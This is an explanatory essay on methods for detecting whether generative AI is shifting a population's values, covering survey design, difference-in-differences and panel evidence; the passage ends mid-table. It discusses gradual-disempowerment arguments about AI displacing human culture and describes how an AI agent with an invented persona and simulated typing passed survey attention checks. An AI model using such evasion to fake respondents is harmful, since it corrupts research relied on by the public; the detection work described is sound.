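# How to tell whether AI is changing a population's values

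## What value change is, and what it takes to show that AI caused it

Value change is a shift in the general goals that people treat as important across their lives, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Sociologists and psychologists track it by asking a population the same survey questions every few years. Since late 2022, a growing share of the public has used generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write text or make images on request, and people now consult them about careers, relationships and moral dilemmas. As of December 2026, no study has tied a lasting shift in a population's values to generative AI. Such a study would be hard to do because values change slowly and for many reasons, and AI spread while much else was changing.

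### The argument that culture could slip away

Researchers on AI risk have a particular reason to ask whether AI is changing people's values. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of small steps, without machines suddenly seizing power. They define culture as beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and they follow the study of cultural evolution in treating these as variants that compete to spread. They point out that every variant has so far needed human hosts. Recipes, currencies and ways of settling quarrels spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful patterns spread too, but those that ruined their host community tended to disappear with it.

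The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still made it, chose it and passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over all of these roles, which would weaken the feedback that kept culture roughly compatible with human interests. They add that AI systems could produce and test new cultural variants faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones. In the milder outcome they describe, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America are vibrant but marginal within modern states today. In the severe outcome, people neither understand the culture around them nor benefit from it.

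Culture also forms the preferences by which people judge it. Sahoo (2026) goes further in *Memetic Capture*, arguing that if AI pulled a culture away from human flourishing, the people inside it might never experience the change as a loss. If so, asking them whether they mind would be a poor way to detect the problem. Repeated surveys of people's values, begun before AI arrived, would at least record the change.

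To track the process, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become, and how the transmission of culture changes as AI spreads. They also want tests of how well leading models can sway people emotionally or invent new ideologies. Sahoo proposes a composite index with similar parts, plus a measure of the diversity of what AI produces and selects. All of these metrics describe AI's role in culture, and none measures what people value. A country's priorities could stay the same even if AI made most of its songs, or change through private AI advice that never counted as widely consumed content. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from work by people alone, and might win out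 because they are more efficient. The values expressed in the culture would then shift even though people's survey answers stayed the same.

### Values, attitudes, norms and behaviour

In *Understanding values* (2022), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and hold across situations. He says people rank these goals by importance. Few people object to security or independence, so a person's ranking shows mainly when the two conflict. Surveys therefore try to measure changes in value priorities, meaning how important each value is relative to a person's other values.

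An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a like or dislike of one particular thing, which can be as concrete as a mosquito or as broad as capitalism (Hanel, Foad and Maio, *Attitudes and Values*, 2021). A social norm depends on what people believe about each other. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Norms*, 2011). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not they expect others to. Behaviour is what people do, whatever they value or believe.

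Paid work by women in Saudi Arabia shows how much values, attitudes, norms and behaviour can differ. The values at stake might be equality and tradition. The attitude is a man's opinion on whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The norm is what he thinks other men would approve of, and the behaviour is whether he helps his wife look for a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured the last three among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their own session had agreed. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number and offered all of them a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The share choosing the service was 23% among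 men who weren't told the number and 9 percentage points higher among those who were. Three to five months later, 6% of the wives of men who weren't told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 10 percentage points more in the other group.

Most of these men had already approved, so Bursztyn and colleagues attributed the change to the corrected belief about other men. They did not ask for private opinions again, so they cannot rule out that the information persuaded a few opponents. Still, an analyst who saw only the job applications might have reported a shift in values towards equality that had not happened. An AI system that gives its users information, right or wrong, about what most people think could change their behaviour in the same way without changing their values.

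People's ratings of a value can also stay the same while their understanding of it changes. Hanel and colleagues note that people in most countries rate equality as very important, although equality between women and men varies greatly between countries. Part of the explanation is that people attach the word to different cases. When researchers asked participants in Brazil, India and the UK for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay, and others of ending racism. More than half the participants in a country rarely gave the same example. AI advice could therefore change which cases people think of without changing how they rate equality.

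So evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to the next. Psychologists generally suppose that values guide behaviour through attitudes, but when Hanel and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no study that had traced the whole chain using actual rather than self-reported behaviour. An experiment in which a chatbot changes opinions about a single policy is evidence about an attitude.

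How long a shift in values lasts also matters. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults give advice on other people's dilemmas, some after discussing the dilemma with an AI model and some after reading fixed AI-written text. The conversations shifted reported priorities towards personal interests, but the shift had shrunk to near zero by the next task, which participants did without AI. The researchers distinguish the values active during one judgement, which respond to context, from a person's broader hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years. A shift in a population's values means a change in the hierarchy. Hanel and colleagues summarise a debate over whether anyone can deliberately bring about such a change across a society. Some researchers doubt it because values are so deeply embedded in a society's way of life, while others disagree.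 Large events do seem able to change a society's values. After the 2008 financial crisis, young Europeans came to put more weight on conservation values, which include security and tradition.

### Three separate claims

People who say "AI is changing our values" are usually making three claims: that values have changed, that AI caused the change, and that the change is bad. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

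Climate science has distinguished detection from attribution for decades. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines detection as showing that the climate has changed in some statistical sense, without explaining why. Scientists count a change as detected when chance variation within the system is unlikely to have produced it. Attribution means establishing the most likely causes. Proving a cause beyond doubt would take a controlled experiment on the whole climate, which nobody can run, so the IPCC instead requires that the change fit the expected response to the proposed cause and not fit plausible explanations that leave that cause out. Both conditions apply well to values. Researchers would need to know what an AI effect should look like and show that an ageing population, a recession or social media could not have produced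 the same pattern.

Failing to detect a change is also weaker evidence against an AI effect than it seems. The effect may be small compared with ordinary fluctuation, or the measure may be a poor one for detecting it. The IPCC gives the example of global average rainfall, which changes little with warming because some latitudes get wetter while others get drier. An average value score could hide an AI effect in the same way if AI pushed half of a population towards tradition and the other half away from it. AI could also have an effect when nothing seems to have changed, by cancelling a drift that would otherwise have happened.

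The claim that a change is bad requires a standard for telling legitimate influence from loss of control, which no survey can supply. Sahoo's definition of "memetic capture" mixes this claim with others. It requires that AI agents displace the human processes that make and pass on culture, that culture stop serving human flourishing, and that people no longer notice. Evidence that values had changed, or even that AI had changed them, would leave most of that definition untested.

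### Comparing with what would have happened

Claiming that AI caused a change means comparing what happened to a population with what would have happened to it without AI (the counterfactual). The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report notes that many attribution methods rely on this kind of comparison. Climate scientists can simulate a world without the extra greenhouse gas, but nobody has a comparable model of a society without chatbots, so researchers have to find real people who can stand in for that society.

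The obvious comparison group is people who do not use AI, but confounders can make the comparison misleading. A confounder affects both AI use and values, which creates a misleading link between them. Age is a likely one. If younger people use AI more and care less about tradition, users will look less traditional even if AI has no effect. People's values may also affect whether they use AI. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a Pew survey to relate generative AI use to attitudes towards AI, adjusting for age, education, income, political ideology and other factors. The analysis is explicitly non-causal, because a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of use on attitudes from the effect of earlier attitudes on who uses AI.

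Measuring both groups twice helps. Difference-in-differences is the change in an exposed group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose a survey scores the importance of independence on a numerical scale:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Non-users | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The non-users' change of 0.3 is an estimate of baseline drift, the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the users' change of 0.4 gives an estimated effect of AI use of 0.1. Looking only at users would have given an estimate of 0.4, four times as large.

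Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on how much people's answers already differ, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a shift of 0.31 to 0.43 scale points equaled 0.37 to 0.51 SD, so one SD was about 0.84 points. If answers about independence had an SD of 0.8, the estimate of 0.1 would be an eighth of an SD.

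This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, users and non-users would have changed by the same amount. The two groups can start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them, so the method can work despite some unmeasured confounders. It fails if the users were already changing at a different rate. If their taste for independence was already growing faster and would have reached 3.4 without AI, the true effect is zero, but the table looks exactly the same. This is a serious worry because people choose whether to use AI, and a change in what they want from life may be part of why they start. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out what must be true of such choices, and of how outcomes change over time, for the assumption to hold.

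No data can confirm the assumption directly because, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, it concerns how the exposed group would have fared without exposure, which nobody observes. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. Parallel earlier trends are reassuring but, according to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore recommends a formal analysis of how well the conclusion holds up if the trends were not quite parallel. In the example, a gap of 0.1 between the trends, which is small on a survey scale, would eliminate the whole estimate.

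The choice of scale also affects whether two groups appear to change in parallel, a point that *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) makes about the method in general. Suppose agreement with a statement rises from 20% to 30% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another. Both groups rose by 10 percentage points, but relative to where they started, the first rose by half and the second by a quarter.

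*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further requirements. People must not change in anticipation of the exposure, and the exposure of one group must not affect the other. The second is harder to meet with AI, since non-users also read AI-written text and talk to people who use it. If this indirect exposure produced 0.1 of the non-users' 0.3 change, and had the same effect on users, then AI raised the users' score by 0.2 but the comparison finds only 0.1. If AI moved everyone equally, the estimate would be zero, however large the change. Newer versions of the method allow for such spillover, but they need some measure of who received how much exposure.

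### The order of the work

Short experiments alone cannot show whether AI is changing a population's values. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about health, argues that most existing studies treat AI as a one-time exposure within a single task and measure the outcome soon afterwards. It argues that studying the effects of sustained use requires following people for years and making comparisons that use changes in policy or model versions.

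Before testing whether AI caused a change in values, researchers need a survey that can register changes in priorities, with waves from before generative AI so they can estimate how fast values drift on their own. They also need to know how much each person is exposed to AI, directly and indirectly. Before looking at the results, they should write down which way they would expect values to move if people are coming to resemble the models they talk to. If they instead pick the most striking trend and then ask whether AI explains it, they can no longer judge fairly how likely it was to arise by chance. They can then calculate the smallest effect they could detect with the data, and whether they could detect people's values becoming more alike even if the average stayed the same.

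Researchers should establish that values have shifted before they look for causes. They can then draw on experiments with AI use, evidence of how television and the internet affected values, and comparisons of places where AI arrived at different times. They also have to rule out other causes, such as social media and the pandemic. Text is another record of values, but *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) observes that the models scholars now use to measure culture are also changing it, which compromises that record. Researchers should ask whether a shift amounts to disempowerment only after it has passed all these tests.

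## Choosing a survey that can register the change

Four long-running surveys included questions about values before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have repeated many of them since. The World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study (EVS) began in 1981. The European Social Survey (ESS) runs more often, and the General Social Survey (GSS) covers the United States. Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures value priorities in more detail, but it is a set of questions without a regular survey of its own.

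| | What it asks about | Whom | How often | Same people again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | Religion, family, politics, trust, morality | Adults in over 120 countries so far | Waves lasting several years, since 1981 | Rarely; the Netherlands is an exception |
| EVS | Much the same as the WVS | Adults in European countries | Every nine years since 1981 | Generally no |
| ESS | A short Schwartz values scale, plus social and political attitudes | People aged 15 and over in European countries | About every two years since 2002 | Generally no |
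| GSS | Religion, morality, trust, confidence in institutions | US adults | Since 1972, now every two years | Only in some years |
| PVQ-RR | 19 values, through 57 short portraits | Anyone a researcher recruits | Whenever a researcher uses it | If the researcher goes back to them |

### What the questions measure

The best-known product of the WVS is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots each country as a point. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes its two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly reflects how important religion is in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a wish to have a say in decisions.

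The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the axes from ten measures. The vertical axis uses questions about the importance of God, the qualities children should learn, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The horizontal axis uses questions about happiness, trust in other people, views of homosexuality, whether someone has signed a petition, and whether people put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and political participation. Researchers average the answers by country and then run a factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions underlying answers that tend to rise and fall together. Two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries. A country's position on each axis is a weighted sum of its averages, with more weight on the questions most closely tied to that axis.

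The map was built to compare societies and is poorly suited to detecting an effect of AI. Its ten survey answers include whether people have signed a petition, which is behaviour, and how happy they are, which is not a value either. A country could therefore move towards "survival values" because its people had become less happy. The answers are also much less closely correlated among individuals within a country than across countries. When a country moves on the map, analysts should check which answers changed. The map may be more useful for forecasting. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel 2011) argues that a few variables make cultural change roughly predictable, and it predicts the position of each country likely to join the next survey wave. A similar forecast from pre-2022 data would give researchers a baseline for the current wave.

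The PVQ-RR comes closer to measuring priorities. Each of its 57 items describes a person who considers something important, such as forming their own opinions, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Three items cover each of the 19 values. Rahman and colleagues explain that Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (which includes achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (which includes concern for other people and nature).

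Some respondents give high ratings to nearly everything. To correct for this, researchers centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating over all 57 items from their score on each value. If Ana gives security a 5 and her average is also 5, her centred score is 0. If Ben gives security a 4 and his average is 3, his centred score is +1, so security is a higher priority for him than for Ana, even though her raw score is higher.

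Because every value has the same number of items, a person's 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so one score can rise only if at least one other falls. A drop in tradition may therefore reflect only a rise in achievement. Centring also removes any change that affects all values equally. If AI made people care less about every value by the same amount, the centred scores would not change. Researchers should report the uncentred averages too, although a fall in those could also mean that people had started using the scale differently.

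The questionnaire can register changes in values. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to shift people's reported values, with small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute intervention whose effect was still detectable four weeks later. But the questionnaire also registers shifts that soon fade, like the one in their own study. Someone who fills in an online survey just after asking a chatbot for advice might report different priorities the next morning. Asking respondents when they last used a chatbot would help analysts check for this.

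### Which waves fall before and after ChatGPT

The broadest baseline available is the joint file that combines the seventh wave of the World Values Survey with the European Values Study wave that began in 2017. According to the European Values Study, it covers 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. The World Values Survey wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with India following in 2023. Almost all respondents outside India answered before ChatGPT existed.

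The World Values Survey began wave 8 in Canada and Thailand in January 2024 and plans to reach more than 80 countries by the end of 2026 (World Values Survey, 2025). *Survey 2026* reports that the European Values Study began fieldwork in one country in December 2025 and continued elsewhere through 2026. The World Values Survey website offers data files for waves 1 to 7 but not yet for wave 8. National teams may publish from their own data before the public release, so the first results will probably arrive country by country. The European Values Study released the first version of its previous wave's data in December 2018 and the final version in May 2022. At that pace, data from the 2026 wave would start to appear in 2027 and be complete around 2031.

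The ESS and the GSS are quicker. Both have released data collected after ChatGPT's launch, the ESS from a round in 2023 and 2024 and the GSS from 2024. But many people had used AI little or not at all by then, so finding no change in these data would be weaker evidence that AI isn't changing values than finding none in 2026.

Neither the WVS nor the EVS lists AI among the themes of its current wave, though the WVS list includes science and technology, which leaves room for a question on AI. The WVS accepted proposals for new questions until 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT came out, according to *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, a call circulated by the International Political Science Association. The call invited questions on subjects including misinformation and social media, but not on AI. National teams can still add up to 40 questions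 of their own. Where they have not asked about AI use, researchers will have to get exposure data from elsewhere, such as the AI questions in Gallup's 2026 World Poll. With that data they will be able to compare groups or countries, but not individual users and non-users.

The UK's WVS is unusually well timed. Most countries' wave 7 surveys date from before the pandemic or its early phase, so comparing them with wave 8 mixes the pandemic's effects with any effect of AI. The UK's last survey took place in 2022, and its next was due in 2026. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, describes the 2022 survey as taking place in the immediate aftermath of Covid-19. The British comparison therefore starts after the worst of the pandemic, though people were still recovering.

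### Following a population and following people

Most of these surveys are repeated cross-sections, which put the same questions to a new sample each time. This is the right design for detecting change in a population, because each sample includes the young adults and immigrants who have joined since the last one. But it shows only the net change. Suppose 30% of people put independence above security in 2020 and 30% do so in 2026. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a tenth of the population moved in each direction, with AI users going one way and everyone else the other. The average can also shift without any individual changing, as older people die and younger people with different values take their place.

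A panel survey questions the same people at each wave, so researchers can use it to tell these cases apart. *World Value Survey*, by Mark Boukes, describes a panel element in the Dutch branch of the WVS that allows comparisons within the same person across 2012, 2020 and 2026, alongside questions on exposure to news media. With three waves, researchers can check whether heavy AI users were already changing at the same yearly rate before 2020. The test is imperfect because the period from 2020 to 2026 also includes most of the pandemic, and people's values may change faster at some ages than at others.

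The Dutch panel has a more basic limit. Its original members were at least 18 in 2012 and at least 32 by 2026, so they include none of the young adults among whom AI use is most common. A panel needs new recruits to describe the current population.

People also drop out of panels, and those who remain tend to differ from those who leave. Comparing each remaining person with their own earlier answers keeps differences in starting values from being mistaken for change, but it fails if people leave for reasons connected with the change itself. Someone who loses a job to automation, moves city and stops answering letters may be just the sort of person whose values AI has affected. Taking the survey repeatedly can also affect people's answers. Rahman and colleagues note that merely asking people to reflect on their values can shift the priorities they report. Researchers should not treat every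 difference between two waves as a change of values, because anyone may tick 4 one year and 5 another without having changed.

### When the survey itself changes

A survey can measure change only if its questions and methods stay the same, and several of these surveys are changing just as AI spreads. The ESS is moving from interviews to questionnaires that people complete on their own, online or on paper. It has therefore replaced its 21-item values scale with 20 shorter, gender-neutral items, according to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The GSS relied mainly on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic forced it online in 2021, and it has combined methods since then. Methods also differ between countries. For the current WVS, interviewers in Indonesia visited people at home, while Switzerland planned an online questionnaire for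 the EVS, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*.

People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than to a screen. If a country's survey switches from interviews to online answers in 2026 and people appear more tolerant of casual sex or less religious than in 2017, part of the change may be due to more candid answers. The best remedy is to use both methods in the same year, assign people to one or the other at random, and subtract the difference in results from the trend. Where a survey has not done this, the safest comparisons are between people who answered by the same method both times.

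Only questions repeated with the same wording can show a trend. The WVS planned to repeat about 150 questions in wave 8 and fill the remaining 40% of the questionnaire with new ones. Even answers to the repeated questions may shift a little if different questions now come before them.

Even identical questions can mean different things to different people. Statisticians check for this by testing measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. At the lowest level, answers to the same questions cluster together in the two groups being compared. At the next, a one-point rise in the underlying value produces the same rise in the answers. At the highest, people who hold the value equally strongly also give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in, and only then can researchers compare the groups' averages. Surveys often fall short of this level across countries, because a translated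 word is slightly stronger or weaker than the original or because people in one place avoid the ends of a scale. This matters less for studying change within one country, as long as the distortion is the same in each wave.

AI could also change how people interpret survey questions. The ESS has long asked people whether they resemble someone who values being creative and thinking up new ideas. By 2026, some respondents may count ideas they developed with a chatbot, while others may have come to think of creativity as whatever a machine didn't do. Their answers could then change even if their values hadn't. Statistical tests can catch some of this if answers to the item become less correlated with answers to others that measure the same value. They will miss it if the meaning of all the items shifts together, so it would be worth asking a small sample in each wave what they had in mind, as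 the studies of equality did.

### When AI fills in the questionnaire

Self-completion also lets AI-generated answers into the data. A respondent can paste in a chatbot's answer or hand the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser on its own. An early study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about 30% of paid online workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making copying harder cut this share by about half. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question.

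Most researchers can treat survey answers generated by AI models as noise, but researchers studying AI's effect on values cannot, because these answers can look like the change they are trying to detect. If people are coming to share the values that models express, the average answer should move towards the models' answers. It will also move that way if models fill in some of the questionnaires and nobody's values have changed. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that models answer the PVQ-RR differently from people. Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, so contamination could be mistaken for people's values becoming more alike.

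The error equals the share of questionnaires completed by AI times the gap between the models' average answer and the human average. If AI completed an eighth of the questionnaires and the gap were one SD, the survey would show a false shift of an eighth of an SD, as large as the effect in the earlier example about independence. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't remove the error, because people who let a chatbot answer for them are AI users almost by definition.

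In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood showed how convincing an automated respondent can be. He gave an agent an invented identity, a memory of its previous answers and a prompt of about 500 words. It typed one key at a time, with typos. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, and it usually declined tasks that would have exposed abilities few people have, such as writing code in an old programming language. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in any of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each.

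The agent's answers to personality questionnaires are more relevant to values. They were coherent but rather virtuous, averaging above 6 out of 7 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness. The agent never endorsed two items on a scale that measures a desire for chaos, which Westwood suggests is probably because of the model's safety training. A values survey with many such respondents would make the public look kinder and more orderly than it is.

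Researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's agent completed a survey it had been given, which is far easier than opening an account on a commercial platform, building a credible history and evading the checks on devices and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific can check the detection tool.

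*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence so far. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans fail them. Several tests were useless because many humans failed them. The five best flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific, about 20% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on MTurk. Some of those flagged online may have been people who looked up or pasted answers. The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know them in advance, but never caught one whose designer did. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and each survey paid $1, so using it for profit made no sense. The cost would matter much less to someone trying to influence a result, and it may fall.

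Zhang and colleagues also showed how flagged answers can distort a finding. They asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents rated it 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. An analyst who kept those responses could have mistaken the higher average for growing public acceptance of AI. But if some of the flagged respondents were real people who use AI and consider it ethical, removing them hides their opinion. A values study should report its results both with and without the suspect answers.

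Human fraud can do similar damage. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Leib Litman of the survey company CloudResearch describes showing pictures of everyday objects to MTurk respondents with a record of poor answers. 96% of them used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, which suggests that people in India were answering surveys meant for Americans. Their answers may be sincere, but would still distort an estimate of Americans' values.

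The major values surveys are better protected than these platforms because they choose whom to invite. Westwood thinks AI agents probably can't get into samples drawn from postal addresses. But the person invited can still use a chatbot, and this is hard to detect in the WVS because it generally has no open-ended questions, while the most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found looks at how people type. Software that judges only the text is not an adequate substitute. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, although traces of the agents' behaviour improved detection.

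Adding one or two questions that require typing would let researchers check a values survey for chatbot use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting were fairly reliable signs of such use, whereas telling people not to use AI had less effect. It recommends recording keystrokes and asking people directly whether they used AI. Surveys moving online could also keep interviewers for a random part of the sample. If values seemed to shift towards those of AI models only among people who answered without an interviewer, AI-generated answers would be a likelier explanation than a change in the population's values.

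## Measuring how fast values change without AI

Values were changing long before generative AI. In 1972, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Because AI also reaches non-users indirectly, studying them is not enough to estimate how fast values would change without it. Researchers also need surveys from before ChatGPT.

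### Lasting and temporary changes of mind

The GSS asks whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Suppose a woman disagrees in 2008 and agrees in 2010. She may have changed her mind for good. Or she may have a settled view somewhere in the middle and have leaned one way on one day and the other way on another. Kiley and Vaisey turn these possibilities into two models:

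- **Active updating:** answer now = previous answer + new influence
- **Settled dispositions:** answer now = personal baseline + temporary influence

Under active updating, a change lasts until something else changes it, while under settled dispositions, people drift back to a baseline they formed before the survey began.

Distinguishing between the models takes at least three interviews, because both allow a person's answers to differ between two. Suppose the woman answers 2 and then 4 on a four-point scale. If she has updated her view, the best guess for her third answer is 4, and her first answer no longer matters. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good clues to it, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give the second answer, relative to the first, when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 means dispositions are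 settled, and a weight near 1 means people update. Random error in the answers pulls the weight towards 0.5, so even an item on which everyone updated would have a weight below 1.

They applied this test to 183 items from three GSS panels conducted between 2006 and 2014. In each panel, the same adults were interviewed three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the items. On most items, the weight was between 0.5 and 0.6.

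One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half (129) would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as showing evidence of lasting change. This is a little low, since some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If everyone who really changed their mind kept to the new answer, the number would be about 37, still under 2% of the sample. This item had a higher weight than three-quarters of the others.

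The exceptions are useful for thinking about AI. People's confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had a weight of 0.95 in the panel during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely under Obama. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the administration people were judging had changed. The same could happen with a question about trust in technology in the 2020s. Changes in behaviour that other people help to sustain, such as going to church, also tended to be more lasting than changes in private opinions.

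All six items about gay rights showed updating, at a time when the subject was constantly in the news and leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but mostly because younger people with different views were replacing older ones. The item closest to a value, on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, showed some lasting change without any such publicity. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that becoming a parent may change people's minds about it.

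Younger people updated their views more on some subjects. There was no evidence of updating after the age of 30 on whether most people can be trusted, or on whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. But of the 22 items on which age made a consistent difference, older people updated more on eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

The test looks only at whether people change relative to one another, so AI could shift a whole population without affecting the result. If everyone's answer rose by half a point, for example, the weight would stay at 0.5. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly fills this gap. It analysed each GSS panel separately, which gave 536 datasets from the same 183 items, and compared models with and without a change in the average. A settled-dispositions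 model fitted best in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model, in which nobody updates and the average does not move, still fitted acceptably in 83% of cases. So over four years, most averages moved too little for these panels to detect.

This is a second analysis of the same interviews, so it does not show that the result holds elsewhere or over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US. It finds that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on what has already happened to them. But these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuate a good deal from year to year.

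The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers should have asked how much people change instead of whether they do. It excludes random fluctuation, then calculates what share of the remaining variation comes from people changing rather than from differences they already had. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but generally small. It was less common among US college graduates than among other Americans. If AI users are more likely to be graduates, researchers who don't account for education could mistake this difference for an effect of AI.

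Most of these items measure attitudes and behaviour rather than value priorities, and a chatbot that gives personal advice every day may be unlike anything that influenced people in 2010. Still, given this evidence, researchers can reasonably start by assuming that most changes in adults' answers will not last. This is consistent with the shift that Rahman and colleagues produced with AI conversations, which had almost vanished by the next task. A lasting effect seems more likely among teenagers and people in their twenties, whose views are less settled. It could also occur among older adults if AI made an issue as prominent as gay rights were around 2010.

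Researchers therefore also need at least two survey waves after people start using AI. The Dutch panel can show whether changes between 2012 and 2020 lasted, but a change that first appears in 2026 might be gone by the next wave.

### How far countries have moved

A country's average can move a good deal just because younger people replace older ones. If 15% of adults die over ten years, and the young adults who replace them score one SD higher on independence than those who died, the average rises by 0.15 SD.

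In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) traced how 40 countries moved on the Inglehart-Welzel map between about 1999 and 2023, to check how well AI models reproduce those movements. They used 134 national surveys from four waves of the WVS. For each country, they divided the distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it travelled. The result, which they call straightness, is 1 for a country that never changed direction and close to 0 for one that ended near where it began.

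Some apparent turns arise only because each survey happened to reach different people. To allow for this, Daryani and colleagues repeatedly resampled each survey's respondents at random and recalculated the country's path. They classified a path as steady only if its straightness stayed clearly high across these samples. They classified it as reversing only if its straightness stayed clearly low, it included a sharp turn, and the reversal also appeared on a separately constructed index of values. Vietnam's apparent reversal did not appear on that index, so they classified the country as unclear.

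| Path | Number of countries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Steady direction | 10 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, the Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Reversal | 6 | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Little movement | 4 | Colombia, Cyprus, the Philippines, Russia |
| Unclear | 20 | Including Australia, China, Mexico and the United States |

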